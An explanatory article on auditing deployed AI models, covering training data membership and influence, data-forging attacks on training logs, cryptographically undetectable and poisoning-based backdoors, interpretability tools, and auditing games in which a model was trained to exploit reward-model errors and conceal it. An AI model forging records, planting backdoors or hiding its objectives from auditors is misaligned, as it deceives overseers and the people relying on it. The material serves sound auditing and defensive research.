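# Inspecting what a deployed AI model has learned: methods for auditing its contents and the influence of its training data

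## What there is to audit in a trained model

A modern AI model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, gets its abilities from data rather than from rules written by its developers. The developers run a training procedure over a very large collection of text to produce a file of numbers called weights. Auditing the model means gathering evidence about what it can do, which data went into it, and what difference particular data made. Auditors cannot read the weights as they would a ledger or source code, so they work mostly from indirect evidence, and how much they can get depends on what the developer lets them see.

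### From data to weights

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a neural network as layers of connected processing nodes. Each node combines numbers from the previous layer and passes the result on. A weight is the strength of one connection, and large models have billions of weights. Training adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes.

For a language model the task is to predict the next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each position in a text the model gives every possible next token a probability. The loss is a number for how badly that went: the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. Suppose the text reads "The court adjourned until Monday" and the model gave "Monday" a probability of 0.10. The loss on that token is −ln 0.10, or about 2.30. The training program then computes the gradient, which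 is the direction and rate at which the loss changes as each weight changes, and moves every weight a small step in whichever direction lowers the loss:

θ(new) = θ(old) − η ∇ℓ(z; θ(old))

Here θ stands for all the weights, z for the training example, ℓ for the loss, ∇ℓ for its gradient and η for the step size. After the step, "Monday" might get a probability of 0.11, which lowers the loss to 2.21.

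Each training step usually updates a model's weights using many examples at once. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, reran a late stage in the training of OLMo 2 1B, a small model from the Allen Institute for AI. The stage ran for 23,852 steps, each covering 512 chunks of 4,096 tokens, or about 2.1 million tokens. A news article of 1,000 tokens would make up about one two-thousandth of the tokens in a step, and every later step would change the same weights again.

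Developers repeat the procedure in stages, with different data each time. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually full account because the Allen Institute released the data, code, training logs and intermediate checkpoints (saved snapshots of the weights) for that family of models. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens, mostly text from web crawls and academic papers. Mid-training then added 100 billion tokens chosen to improve mathematics, code and question answering, and a further 50 or 100 billion prepared the models for long documents.

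Post-training then turns a text predictor into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on example answers. In preference tuning, it trains on pairs of answers, and each step makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers to a set of prompts, a program scores them, for instance by checking a sum, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. For the 32-billion-weight version of Olmo 3, the base stages took about 47 days and post-training about nine. Post-training matters more than that ratio suggests, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing part of recent gains in capability to it. Earlier training still affects the model afterwards. Banaei and colleagues inserted known documents into mid-training and found that 89% of their average effect on the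 model's predictions survived the full post-training recipe. The training data of a deployed model therefore includes web pages, written answers, ranked pairs, prompts and text that the model itself generated, so even a complete record of the web pages would cover only part of it.

### Four questions that sound alike

"What is in this model?" can mean at least four things.

An auditor can ask about a model's *contents*, meaning what it can produce or tends to do. For example, the model may recite a passage, mark down job applicants with foreign names, or write flawed code whenever a certain phrase appears in the prompt. These are facts about the weights, whatever data shaped them. An auditor can also ask about *membership*, meaning whether a particular item was in the training dataset. An item can have been in the dataset even if it left no measurable trace in the model.

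The *influence* of a training item x is the difference between how the model behaves and how it would have behaved if trained without x. Let A(D) be the model produced by training on dataset D, and let f be a measure of some behaviour, such as the probability of a given sentence. The influence of x is then f(A(D)) − f(A(D without x)). The model without x usually does not exist, so researchers must either train it, which is expensive, or estimate the difference. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) note in *A Survey of Data Attribution* that x may be anything from a single token to a whole domain of text.

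*Absence*, finally, means that the developer did not use an item. It is the negation of membership but needs quite different evidence. One matching record is enough to establish membership, while establishing absence requires a list of everything the developer used at every stage, and some reason to believe the list is complete. A test that finds no sign of the item may have been too weak to detect it.

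Suppose forty newspapers publish the same news agency story on their sites, most of them with a new headline and a trimmed ending. A developer's web crawler collects 39 versions but misses the one in the *Courier*, which blocks crawlers. When the *Courier*'s lawyers give the developer's model the opening two sentences, it continues the story word for word.

They are right about the model's contents, since it can reproduce the text, but wrong about membership, since the *Courier*'s page was never in the data. That page therefore had no influence. Each of the other 39 pages probably had little influence on its own, because a model trained on the remaining 38 would probably recite the story just as well, though a model trained on none of them probably would not. The developer can truthfully state that it did not train on the *Courier*'s page, but this will mislead anyone who takes it to mean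 that the story was absent.

In the 2025 paper *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, researchers collected passages that a model could complete verbatim, removed them from the training data and trained the model again from scratch. The new model still completed 40% of them. The researchers attribute this to some passages being simple enough for a model to complete without having seen them, and to limits in the word-overlap rule that defined "removed".

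### Why companies ask

Copyright disputes depend on both membership (whether a developer copied a work) and contents (whether the model now outputs it). Under privacy law, revealing membership can be harmful by itself. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) points out that if a model is trained on records of patients in a mental-health study, confirming that a named person is in the training set discloses something about that person even when the record contains no diagnosis. It also gives the opposite case of a national census, where membership reveals nothing because everyone is included.

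A company worried about bias first examines what the model has learned, then traces which training data influenced it if the company wants to fix the cause. Buyers have another reason to check whether particular data was in the training set. They often choose between suppliers by test scores, and if a model was trained on the test questions, its score will overstate its ability.

Tampering and dependence on a supplier tend to occur together. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) describe a hypothetical case in which a financial advisory firm deploys another company's AI assistant. Over several weeks, the assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product, and it eventually triggers an unauthorised transaction. The cause could be poisoned fine-tuning data, a corrupted document in the assistant's reference store, a malicious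 instruction hidden in its input, a model update or a weak check on its permissions. The firm has the logs and prompts but cannot examine the model. The supplier can examine the model and its training data, but has the most to lose from what it might find. An outside regulator sees only the outputs.

### What an auditor may see

| Access | Contents | Membership | Influence | Absence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
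| Queries only | Whatever the prompts happen to reach | Statistical evidence, best where the interface returns probabilities | No | No |
| Weights | More ways to search | Statistical evidence for any text | Not without the training data | No |
| Intermediate checkpoints | When a tendency appeared | Stronger statistical evidence | Down to a stage of training | No |
| Training data | Hints about where to look | Direct search | By retraining, given the recipe and the computers | Only if the data are complete |
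| Training logs | Little | Whether training really read the item | Makes a close rerun possible | Help to show that nothing is missing |

Outside evaluators can usually only query a model, according to Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They can try only a small fraction of the possible prompts, and *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) warns that their results therefore depend on which prompting techniques they choose. Queries can show that a model recites a passage, but not that it never will.

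An auditor who has a model's weights can compute its exact loss on any text, along with its gradients and internal activity. Measuring the influence of training data also requires the training examples, even with influence functions, which estimate an example's effect without retraining the model.

Checkpoints let an auditor trace how a model changed during training. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares models before and after each stage of post-training, and *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) similarly follows bias from pretraining onward. The latter also reports that, for OLMo 2 1B, the digital fingerprint of the published base model did not match that of the last checkpoint in the series it supposedly came from. If that can happen in one of the most open releases, an auditor of a commercial model should check early on which checkpoint the deployed model descends from.

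A direct search of the training data is nearly conclusive about membership, meaning whether a given document was in the data. Banaei and colleagues needed documents that OLMo 2 had never seen, so they searched all 8.3 tebibytes (about nine trillion bytes) of its published base training data for shared runs of 40 words or more. As a result, they discarded 156 documents that they had picked as new. They note that shorter or heavily reworded overlaps may remain. This is about as strong as evidence of absence gets, and it was possible only because the Allen Institute had published the data.

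Training logs link the dataset to the weights. They can record the order in which the program read the data, the random seed that fixed that order, and the computing time used. Without logs, a developer could withhold one dataset out of ten undetected. Brundage and colleagues call this the completeness problem, the need to confirm that no relevant system or training run has gone undisclosed.

The usual labels for access can hide these distinctions, so it is better for a contract to name the files. There is little dispute that black-box access means queries only. Brundage and colleagues include the training data in white-box access, as do Dehghantanha and Homayoun. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, limits the term to weights, code and training procedures, and puts the data "outside the box". Some authors use grey-box access to mean partial access to a model's internals, while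 others use it to mean access to deployment logs.

Few developers offer much of what is listed below the top row of the table. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) reports that competition is making companies more restrictive about data and model design. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) reports that assurance firms in Britain name lack of information as an obstacle to their work, and lists commercial confidentiality among their clients' reasons for withholding it.

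### How often a test is wrong

Auditors without access to the training data use statistical tests to judge whether a document was in it, and such tests make mistakes. A typical test scores each document higher the more familiar its text is to the model, then labels every document at or above some threshold "used". The true positive rate is the share of used documents that the test labels "used", and the false positive rate is the share of unused documents that it labels "used".

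Suppose four used documents score 9, 7, 6 and 3, and four unused ones score 8, 5, 2 and 1. If the test flags every document that scores 6 or higher, it flags three of the four used documents, a true positive rate of 75%, and one of the four unused ones, a false positive rate of 25%. Raising the threshold to 9 eliminates the false positive but leaves only one true positive. AUC summarizes performance over all thresholds as the chance that a randomly chosen used document scores higher than a randomly chosen unused one. Here the used document scores higher in 12 of the 16 possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect test would give 1.0.

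A test with an AUC of 0.75 can be nearly useless for identifying which documents a model was trained on. Banaei and colleagues reached 0.767 by comparing the model with a second one whose training data differed only in the documents they had swapped in, a comparison no outsider could make. At a false positive rate of 1%, their test caught 3.8% of the used documents. If a publisher ran it at that rate on 1,000 articles, 100 of which the developer had used, it would flag about four of those 100 and nine of the other 900, so most of the accusations would be false.

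Even the 1% holds only if the unused documents that set the threshold resemble the ones in dispute, and that condition would fail for the *Courier*'s lawyers. In *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) took 200 real news stories that had run on several sites in slightly different versions. They calibrated a standard test to a 1% false positive rate, using models that had seen no version of the story. When they applied it to models that had trained on other versions but not on the exact article in question, the test wrongly called the article "used" 99.7% of the time. The same kind of score did very well at detecting whether *some* version was in the data, with an AUC of 0.98. They conclude that to establish which version the developer used, an auditor needs outside records such as the training set itself, signed lists of its contents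 or access logs.

### What assurance means

Writers on AI use "assurance" loosely. The UK government uses it for any means of measuring, evaluating and communicating how trustworthy a system is, which a developer can do for itself. Diakopoulos suggests using it for checks by a company's own product team, as distinct from an audit. A firm that relies on someone else's model needs something narrower, which is an independent party's conclusion on whether a company's claim holds, given with a stated level of confidence. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) lists a specific claim, a scope and criteria as requirements for such a judgement, in addition to evidence. If the claim is "No customer records went into the fine-tuning data", the scope specifies which fine-tuning runs it covers, and the criteria determine whether an anonymised record counts as a customer record.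 How much confidence the conclusion deserves depends largely on the auditor's access. An auditor who can only query the model has no good way to confirm this claim, because it asserts that something is absent from the data.

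## Why weights do not identify the data that made them: the mathematical results

A parcel company wants to predict delivery times from distances. It fits a straight line, minutes = a + b × kilometres, choosing the a and b that make the total squared error as small as possible. The result is a model with two weights. Here are two sets of deliveries that the company might have used:

| Distance | Minutes in dataset A | Minutes in dataset B | Minutes on the fitted line |
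|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 16 | 14 | 15 |
| 2 km | 18 | 22 | 20 |
| 3 km | 26 | 24 | 25 |

In both datasets the average distance is 2 km, the average time is 20 minutes and the best slope is 5 minutes per kilometre. Both therefore give a = 10 and b = 5, although they have no delivery in common. Someone who knows only these two values cannot work out which dataset the company used.

Seeing the training steps would not distinguish A from B either. Suppose the company reached the line by gradient descent, using all three deliveries in every step. The gradient depends on the deliveries only through a few totals, such as the sum of the times (60 in both datasets) and the sum of distance multiplied by time (130 in both). A and B therefore produce the same sequence of steps from any given starting line.

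A fourth delivery of 4 km in 30 minutes would fall exactly on the line, so adding it to dataset A and refitting would give 10 and 5 again. The delivery would be in the training data but have no influence on the result, and no test of the finished line could detect it.

A large model has far more room for traces of its data, but some ambiguity must remain because there are vastly more possible datasets the size of Olmo 3's than possible files of 32 billion weights. For any fixed training procedure, huge numbers of datasets must therefore produce the same file. This counting argument does not show that the alternative datasets would look like real text, or that anyone could find one. Researchers who work on data forging study whether a developer could find one deliberately.

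### Data forging

*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) examines what this ambiguity means for removing people's data from a model, which European data protection law sometimes entitles them to demand. The developer can retrain the model without the data, but this is expensive. Cheaper methods adjust the existing weights towards those that retraining would have produced, and researchers had often judged these methods by how close the two sets of weights were.

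The argument starts from a training log, which lists the weights before each step and the batch of examples used in that step. A verifier repeats each step and accepts the log if every result is within a small distance ε of the next weights in the log. The verifier allows this difference because computers do not reproduce the arithmetic perfectly. A dataset D′ *forges* D if, for any genuine log from D, someone can replace the batches with batches from D′ without changing the weights, and the verifier will still accept the log. Two datasets are *forgeable* if each forges the other.

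The central lemma is that if D and D′ are forgeable with ε = 0, then training on D and training on D′ from the same initial weights can reach exactly the same set of models. Forging does not change the weights in this case, so every model reachable from D is also reachable from D′, and vice versa. Datasets A and B above, each used as a single batch, are forgeable with ε = 0.

Real datasets are unlikely to match so neatly, so the rest of the argument allows a small error and relies on averaging. Each training step uses the average gradient of its batch, and large batches from the same source have similar averages. If the gradients of single examples have total variance σ², the chance that the average of b examples lies ε or more from the overall mean is at most σ²/(bε²). With σ² = 1 and ε = 0.1, this bound is 1 for a batch of 100, which excludes nothing, and 0.01 for a batch of 10,000. Thudi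 and colleagues prove that, for training runs of bounded length and any ε above zero, the probability that two datasets from the same source are forgeable approaches 1 as the batches grow.

They also tried forging on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. To hide one image, they took a training step whose batch contained it, drew many random batches from the other images, and kept the batch that produced weights closest to the recorded ones. With batches of 1,000 images, the gap between the two sets of weights was about 10⁻⁶. It stayed below 10⁻⁴ even when they drew on only 1,000 of the 60,000 images.

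A developer could therefore ignore a deletion request, leave the model unchanged and produce a training log that omits the person's data. Inspecting the weights would not reveal this, because training without the data could have produced the same weights. Thudi and colleagues conclude that "trained without this item" describes a procedure and that nobody can verify it from the weights. An auditor can check only whether the developer ran a particular procedure, and that check requires outside scrutiny because a developer with the genuine log can use it to forge another.

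A developer accused of training on someone's data could use the same trick. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri, 2023) considers a case where membership inference, a statistical test for whether an item was in the training data, has correctly flagged an item. The developer responds with a forged log in which training on only the other items produces almost the same model. The paper calls this a proof of repudiation and counts it as valid only if the forged model's weights are very close to the original's and the membership test gives the same answers on both.

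By reusing forged batches across many images, they cut the computation about a thousandfold, which let them test the idea on whole datasets. They produced valid repudiations for at least 98.8% of the handwritten digits and 87.8% of the images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. The word "proof" overstates the result, which shows only that the model could have come from other data. That may be enough to raise doubt in a dispute, but it is much weaker than showing that the model did come from other data.

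A developer would find it harder to deny having trained on unusual data. For logistic regression, a simple yes-or-no classifier, Kong and colleagues prove that their method fails in one-example batches if the disputed example has a component that no other example shares and the model does not already predict it perfectly. For example, if a column for a rare drug is zero for every patient except one, only that patient's record can change the weight for the drug. The people with the most distinctive data may also have the most to fear from exposure.

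### Whether forgeries survive a check

A gap of 10⁻⁶ has to be judged against the gap for an honest log, which Suliman, Halimi and colleagues measured in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024). Redoing an honest training step rarely gives identical weights, because graphics chips may add the same numbers in a different order each time, and rounding can make (a + b) + c differ slightly from a + (b + c). For the digit network, the difference was about 10⁻⁸ on the same type of chip and 10⁻⁷ on another type. By that standard, forgeries of the size that Thudi and colleagues reported would usually stand out.

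When Suliman and colleagues forged entire batches, the errors were at least 10,000 times larger than the largest honest error at standard 32-bit precision. In bfloat16, a coarser number format, they were still about 100 times larger. Replacing only one example in a batch is easier to forge, because the other examples dominate the average. In bfloat16, with batches of 100, some of these forgeries had errors no larger than honest error.

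Even then, the forger has to succeed every time the example appears in training, and results varied widely between training steps. An example that the model already predicts well has a small gradient, so swapping it for another such example changes little. Early in training, the gradient is often large, and existing methods found no good substitute.

The verdict also depends on where the verifier sets ε. On the same type of chip, with the same software and a setting that fixes the order of the additions, Suliman and colleagues got an error of exactly zero. They report that Baluta and colleagues, in earlier work on forging, wanted verifiers to insist on zero and treat any other result as cheating. But with the same setting on two different types of chip, the error was about 10⁻⁶ even without forgery. A verifier who allowed only 10⁻⁸ would reject an honest developer that had trained on different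 hardware, while a more lenient one would make forgery easier. Proving what data a model was trained on also requires redoing every training step. The largest network in these experiments had under six million weights, and Suliman and colleagues accept that full recomputation may be impossible for large models trained on web-scale data.

Existing forgeries borrow examples from the original dataset. For the parcel company's line, a forger could not replace a single example with an invented one, because the gradient reveals the original. Suppose the current line is 10 + 5 × kilometres, and the company takes a training step on one delivery of 2 km in 18 minutes. The line predicts 20 minutes, so the error is 2. With half the squared error as the loss, the gradient is 2 for a and 2 × 2 = 4 for b. Dividing 4 by 2 recovers the distance, and subtracting the error from the prediction recovers the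 time. Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025) show in *The Measure of Deception* that for any linear regression with an intercept (the a in the line), no other single example produces the same gradient if that gradient is not zero.

Batches are different, as datasets A and B showed. Suliman and colleagues prove that for some fully connected networks, infinitely many different batches have exactly the same gradient. They constructed image batches whose gradients matched to within about 10⁻⁷, but they could not guarantee that the pixel values lay in the allowed range of 0 to 255. A verifier could immediately reject a batch outside that range. They conjecture that finding valid exact forgeries is computationally infeasible.

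Dixit and colleagues bound the share of possible data that would work as a forgery. For linear regression on d features, the share of a bounded region where the gradient comes within ε of the target is at most proportional to ε, and to εᵈ when ε is small. With ten features, halving ε divides the second bound by about a thousand. For a broad class of smooth models, they prove a bound proportional to ε^((d−r)/2), where r is an upper limit on the number of directions in which the data can change with little effect on the gradient. These results imply that data drawn at random would almost never work as a forgery.

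However, Dixit and colleagues acknowledge that forgers can construct suitable points by solving the equations instead of drawing them at random. They suggest that such points would look out of place among real data, so statistical tests on the claimed training batches could expose them. That seems plausible for invented data, but their theorems limit only how common forgeries are and do not show that a particular forged document would look odd. If ε stays fixed, the general bound also grows without limit as the number of features rises, so it offers little reassurance about high-dimensional data unless the verifier's tolerance is very tight.

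Together, the replies show that a forger who uses real examples from the same dataset usually leaves an error that a careful verifier would notice, even though the examples look natural. Invented examples can remove the error but may not pass as data. The verifier needs the log and the ability to rerun it to detect either problem, so an auditor who has only the weights can detect neither.

### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

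Weights can also hide what a model does. A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that lets someone who knows its secret change the model's output by slightly altering the input. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays a supplier to train a loan-approval model. The bank can check the model's accuracy on applications it held back, but the supplier may still be able to get any application approved by changing a few insignificant digits, such as the last ones in the loan amount, and could sell that service to applicants.

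They prove two main theorems, which differ in what the bank can inspect and in which models they cover.

| | Black-box inspection | Inspection with full access to the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Classifiers from any training procedure | Classifiers that learn over random Fourier features |
| Assumption | One-way functions exist | Certain lattice problems are hard in the worst case |
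| Guarantee | No efficient test can tell the backdoored model from a clean one by querying it | No efficient test can tell them apart, even with all the weights and the training data |

A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Cryptographers widely believe that such functions exist, and ordinary digital signatures depend on them. Lattice problems involve finding short vectors in regular grids of points in many dimensions, and some newer encryption relies on their difficulty. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The theorems concern what is feasible, so an auditor with unlimited time might still succeed.

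Under the black-box guarantee, nobody without the secret can efficiently find a single input on which the backdoored model and the original disagree, even with the backdoored model's weights. Seeing some altered inputs does not help anyone create new ones. Someone with the weights might still notice that the model contains an extra mechanism, since the theorem does not rule this out.

When an investigator has full access to the weights, the theorem covers a much narrower class, random Fourier feature models. In these models, the first layer consists of random numbers that training never adjusts, and only the next layer learns from data. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for a simple network with one hidden layer, under a different hardness assumption. Neither result covers a language model in which training adjusts every layer over many thousands of steps. The researchers describe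 their work as a proof of concept and leave open whether backdoors of this kind could survive further training. The theorem therefore does not prove that nobody can find a backdoor in a chatbot's weights, and experiments are needed to measure how well investigators do in practice.

For the models that the full-access theorem covers, a dishonest supplier can run the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tamper only with the random numbers. An auditor who checked that the right procedure ran on the right dataset would miss this unless they also checked where the random numbers came from.

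A buyer can sometimes stop a backdoor from working without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a method that adds small random changes to copies of each input and averages the model's answers over them, so that a tiny alteration to the input no longer flips the result. The method works only if the random changes are larger than the alteration, and random changes that are too large make the model less accurate.

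### Backdoors learned from data

In the theorems above, the attacker trains or modifies the model. Often the worry is about an outsider who can only add bad examples to the training data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, shows that such an attacker cannot get the same protection if the secret rule that decides which inputs activate the backdoor enters training only through the labels on poisoned examples.

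The proof uses the training that installs the rule as a way to recover it. To install the rule, the model has to learn it from a limited number of labelled examples well enough to follow it on new inputs. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and obtain an equally accurate copy. Poisoning cannot install a rule that is too hard for any efficient procedure to learn. A secret key does not help the attacker, because the key can affect the weights only through the same labels.

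Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using two secret rules about sequences of 16 numbers. One rule depended on a single secret position. With 10,000 poisoned triggers, the attacker's models followed it with 86% to 94% accuracy on new sequences, and the defender's reconstructions were 85% to 93% accurate. The other rule combined all 16 numbers using secret multipliers. On this rule, both the attacker's models and the defender's reconstructions were about 50% accurate, no better than guessing. The attacker's models still classified 82% to 87% of their own training examples correctly, because they had memorised examples without learning the rule. For three poisoning attacks from earlier research, the defender again did about as well as the attacker.

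The theorem offers an auditor limited reassurance because it is about reconstructing a backdoor's rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists. It assumes that the defender already has a representative set of inputs, correctly labelled as triggers or non-triggers. Kaneko tested one way of getting these from the poisoned model itself, using an existing search method to propose likely triggers and then observing how the model responded. This was enough when the backdoor required a few particular strings to appear together, but it mostly failed within the 10,000-example limit when the backdoor required ten. The search also started from the backdoor's malicious output, which an auditor looking for an unknown backdoor would not have.

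Kaneko's result is consistent with that of Goldwasser and colleagues because Kaneko's attacker controls only labels, while the supplier in the earlier work controls the model or the random numbers used to train it. The newer result therefore gives a company some reassurance about strangers who poison public data with mislabelled examples, but none about a supplier it does not trust.

### What binds an honest developer

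Even a developer that left a document out of its training data cannot prove this by publishing the model, because the same weights might have come from a dataset that included the document. The developer needs training records, and these must include the hardware and software settings, or an accurate log may fail the check. The developer can still measure the influence of training data, which does not require inferring the dataset from the weights.

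Forging a log and planting an undetectable backdoor both require intent to deceive. Honest developers do neither, but the possibility of a backdoor still hurts them, because a customer who can only query their model has no efficient way to rule out the kind that Goldwasser and colleagues describe. Kaneko's theorem applies directly to honest developers, who are the likely victims of poisoned data. They have the weights and know the training procedure, but they lack examples of the trigger.

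## Experiments in reading a model's internals

An auditor who has a model's weights can easily record its activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Interpreting them is hard, and a research field called interpretability is devoted to it. Since 2025, researchers have also tested whether the field's tools help people discover what a model does.

### What a neuron represents

In a language model, each token has a list of several thousand numbers that passes from layer to layer. Each layer contains neurons. A neuron computes a single number from the list, multiplies a fixed pattern by it, and adds the result to the list. If every neuron stood for one concept, an auditor could see which neurons were active when a model marked down a job applicant, and check whether one of them detected foreign names.

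Early research suggested that a single neuron could respond to unrelated things. In a famous example, one neuron in an image-recognition network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. It also seemed that a single fact could depend on many neurons.

The usual explanation for both is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. Suppose a network uses two neurons to represent three concepts as A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87). Later layers measure how strongly a concept is present by multiplying the neurons' activations by the concept's matching entries and adding the results. When only A is present, this gives 1 for A and −0.5 for each of the others. The network can treat negative readings as zero, so each concept can be identified when it occurs alone, although the first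 neuron responds to all three. When A and B are present together, the activations are (0.5, 0.87) and the reading for each is only 0.5. Superposition therefore works best when concepts rarely occur together.

Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes an Anthropic experiment on a tiny network that had to store 400 concepts in 30 neurons. When many concepts were present at once, the network stored only 30 of them, one per neuron. It stored more only when concepts were rarer.

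### Sparse autoencoders

If superposition is the problem, the remedy is to recover the separate concepts from the mixture. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that attempts this. Researchers first run the model on a large amount of text and record the activations x at one layer. They then train the autoencoder to rebuild each x as a sum of fixed patterns d, called features:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

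Each f is the activity of one feature and cannot be negative, b is a constant, and n is usually much larger than the number of entries in x. Training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty, λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ), that grows with the total activity. In the example above, the autoencoder could rebuild (1, 0) exactly as either A or 2A + B + C, because A, B and C add up to zero. The total activity is 1 in the first case and 4 in the second, so the penalty favours the simpler reconstruction.

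To label a feature, researchers collect the passages that activate it most and usually have a language model describe what the passages have in common. An auditor can then run the original model on a suspicious prompt and read the labels of the active features. The labels are guesses based on examples, and the features belong to an approximation of the network. Autoencoders trained on networks with random weights can also score well on the usual summary measures, so high scores are not enough to show that a feature reflects something the network learned.

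### Activation oracles

Reading thousands of feature labels is slow. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes models that answer ordinary questions about another model's activations. Developers make an oracle by fine-tuning a copy of the model under study on examples that pair activations with a question and a written answer. To use it, the auditor:

1. runs the original model on a text and records the activations for each token at one layer;
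2. writes a prompt for the oracle, with one placeholder for each token, and inserts the recorded activations at the placeholders;
3. adds a question, such as "What is this model trying to hide?", and reads the answer.

The oracles could sometimes report information that was in the activations but not in the text, even for fine-tuned models whose activations the oracles had not been trained on.

Activation oracles' answers are less reliable than they sound. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) cites the original developers' warning that an oracle will often answer even when its confidence is low, and a later finding that about half of free-text answers were too generic to check. Asking the same question several times and keeping only answers that agree can partly help. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes a problem this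 would not fix: fine-tuned oracles can have blind spots for particular concepts, which they fail to mention even when the concepts are present in the activations.

### Whether neurons are readable after all

Sparse autoencoders became popular because individual neurons seemed hopeless to interpret. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the evidence. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped find some of the original examples of superposition.

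InceptionV1 is an image network known for a neuron that responds to both cats and cars. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer could be interpreted on their own. Cammarata retrained the network with later improvements to the architecture, keeping the size and training data the same, and found that 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. In smaller versions, neurons covered broader categories, such as many kinds of car, rather than combining unrelated concepts.

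Cammarata treats each neuron in the language model Qwen3-32B as having two "poles", its positive activations and its negative ones. He estimates that about 90% of these poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Many apparent oddities turned out to be extensions of an original role. For example, a neuron that detected "iy" grew to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Cammarata warns against taking the 90% too literally, because it depends on how weak an activation must be for researchers to ignore it and on what they count as one job.

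*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines both what activates neurons and what they contribute to the output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds to questions about a password-cracking tool and about the fourth Gospel. Its effect on the output connects these seemingly unrelated topics, because it adds "John" in both cases (the tool is called John the Ripper). In the cases they sampled, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less, though it could still contribute different concepts on different occasions. They also found that changing a fact usually meant altering many neurons, but most of those neurons represented something related to the fact.

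*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Arora, Wu and colleagues, separately supports using neurons, finding that they describe a model's computation about as compactly as autoencoder features do. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Goodfire's technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues report that switching off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they studied in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B raised the loss by only 2.9%. Given a short written description of a neuron, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate it, although the alternative was random text, which makes the task easier. They accept that some neurons do have several unrelated roles.

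The sparsity result comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to stay within the same 2.9% rise. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even with a perfect label for every neuron, an auditor of a 27-billion-weight model would still have to work out which of hundreds of thousands of labels per token mattered. The result does not refute Cammarata's claim about what individual neurons do, which inneratom-ai plans to test separately.

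### The 2025 auditing game

In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a hidden behaviour, and investigators try to discover what it is. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a game with four teams of investigators.

The hidden behaviour concerned reward models, which imitate human raters by scoring a chatbot's answers during training. The organisers invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving high scores to any recipe that includes chocolate. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents describing all 52 errors, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited the other five, which suggested a general tendency to do whatever the documents said would score highly. The organisers also trained it not to reveal this tendency when asked.

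All four teams could investigate the model, and three also had a representative sample of the training data. After a period of open investigation, each team had to explain one of the odd behaviours and list others with the same cause. Only the three teams with data succeeded. The key step for each was finding the small set of documents about reward models, because the team could then read the list of errors or ask the model for it.

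The fastest team needed one researcher and 90 minutes. The researcher prompted the model with "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and searched the active autoencoder features until one led to the documents. Anthropic later found the documents equally well by using the same sentence in an ordinary semantic search of the training data, which ranks documents by how close their meaning is to a query. The autoencoder result therefore may not show, as it first seemed to, that the method can extract what a model is concealing.

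The autoencoder did better when the investigation started from a symptom, such as a recipe the model wrote for a chocolate omelette. Searching the data with that recipe returned only other recipes, but the features active while the model wrote it included some about reward-model errors. Switching those features on and off showed that they caused the model to add chocolate.

Anthropic cautions against drawing strong conclusions from one game with four teams, and notes that a real fault may not come from a small set of documents. Only one team worked without the data, so its failure could be due to its lack of access or to the team's skill.

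### AuditBench: repeating the game with software investigators

Human teams cannot play the same auditing game twice, because they know the answer after the first round. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced them with an investigator agent, a language model that can use tools, and gave it 56 models to investigate. Each is a version of Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 behaviours, such as inventing citations about AI safety, favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers.

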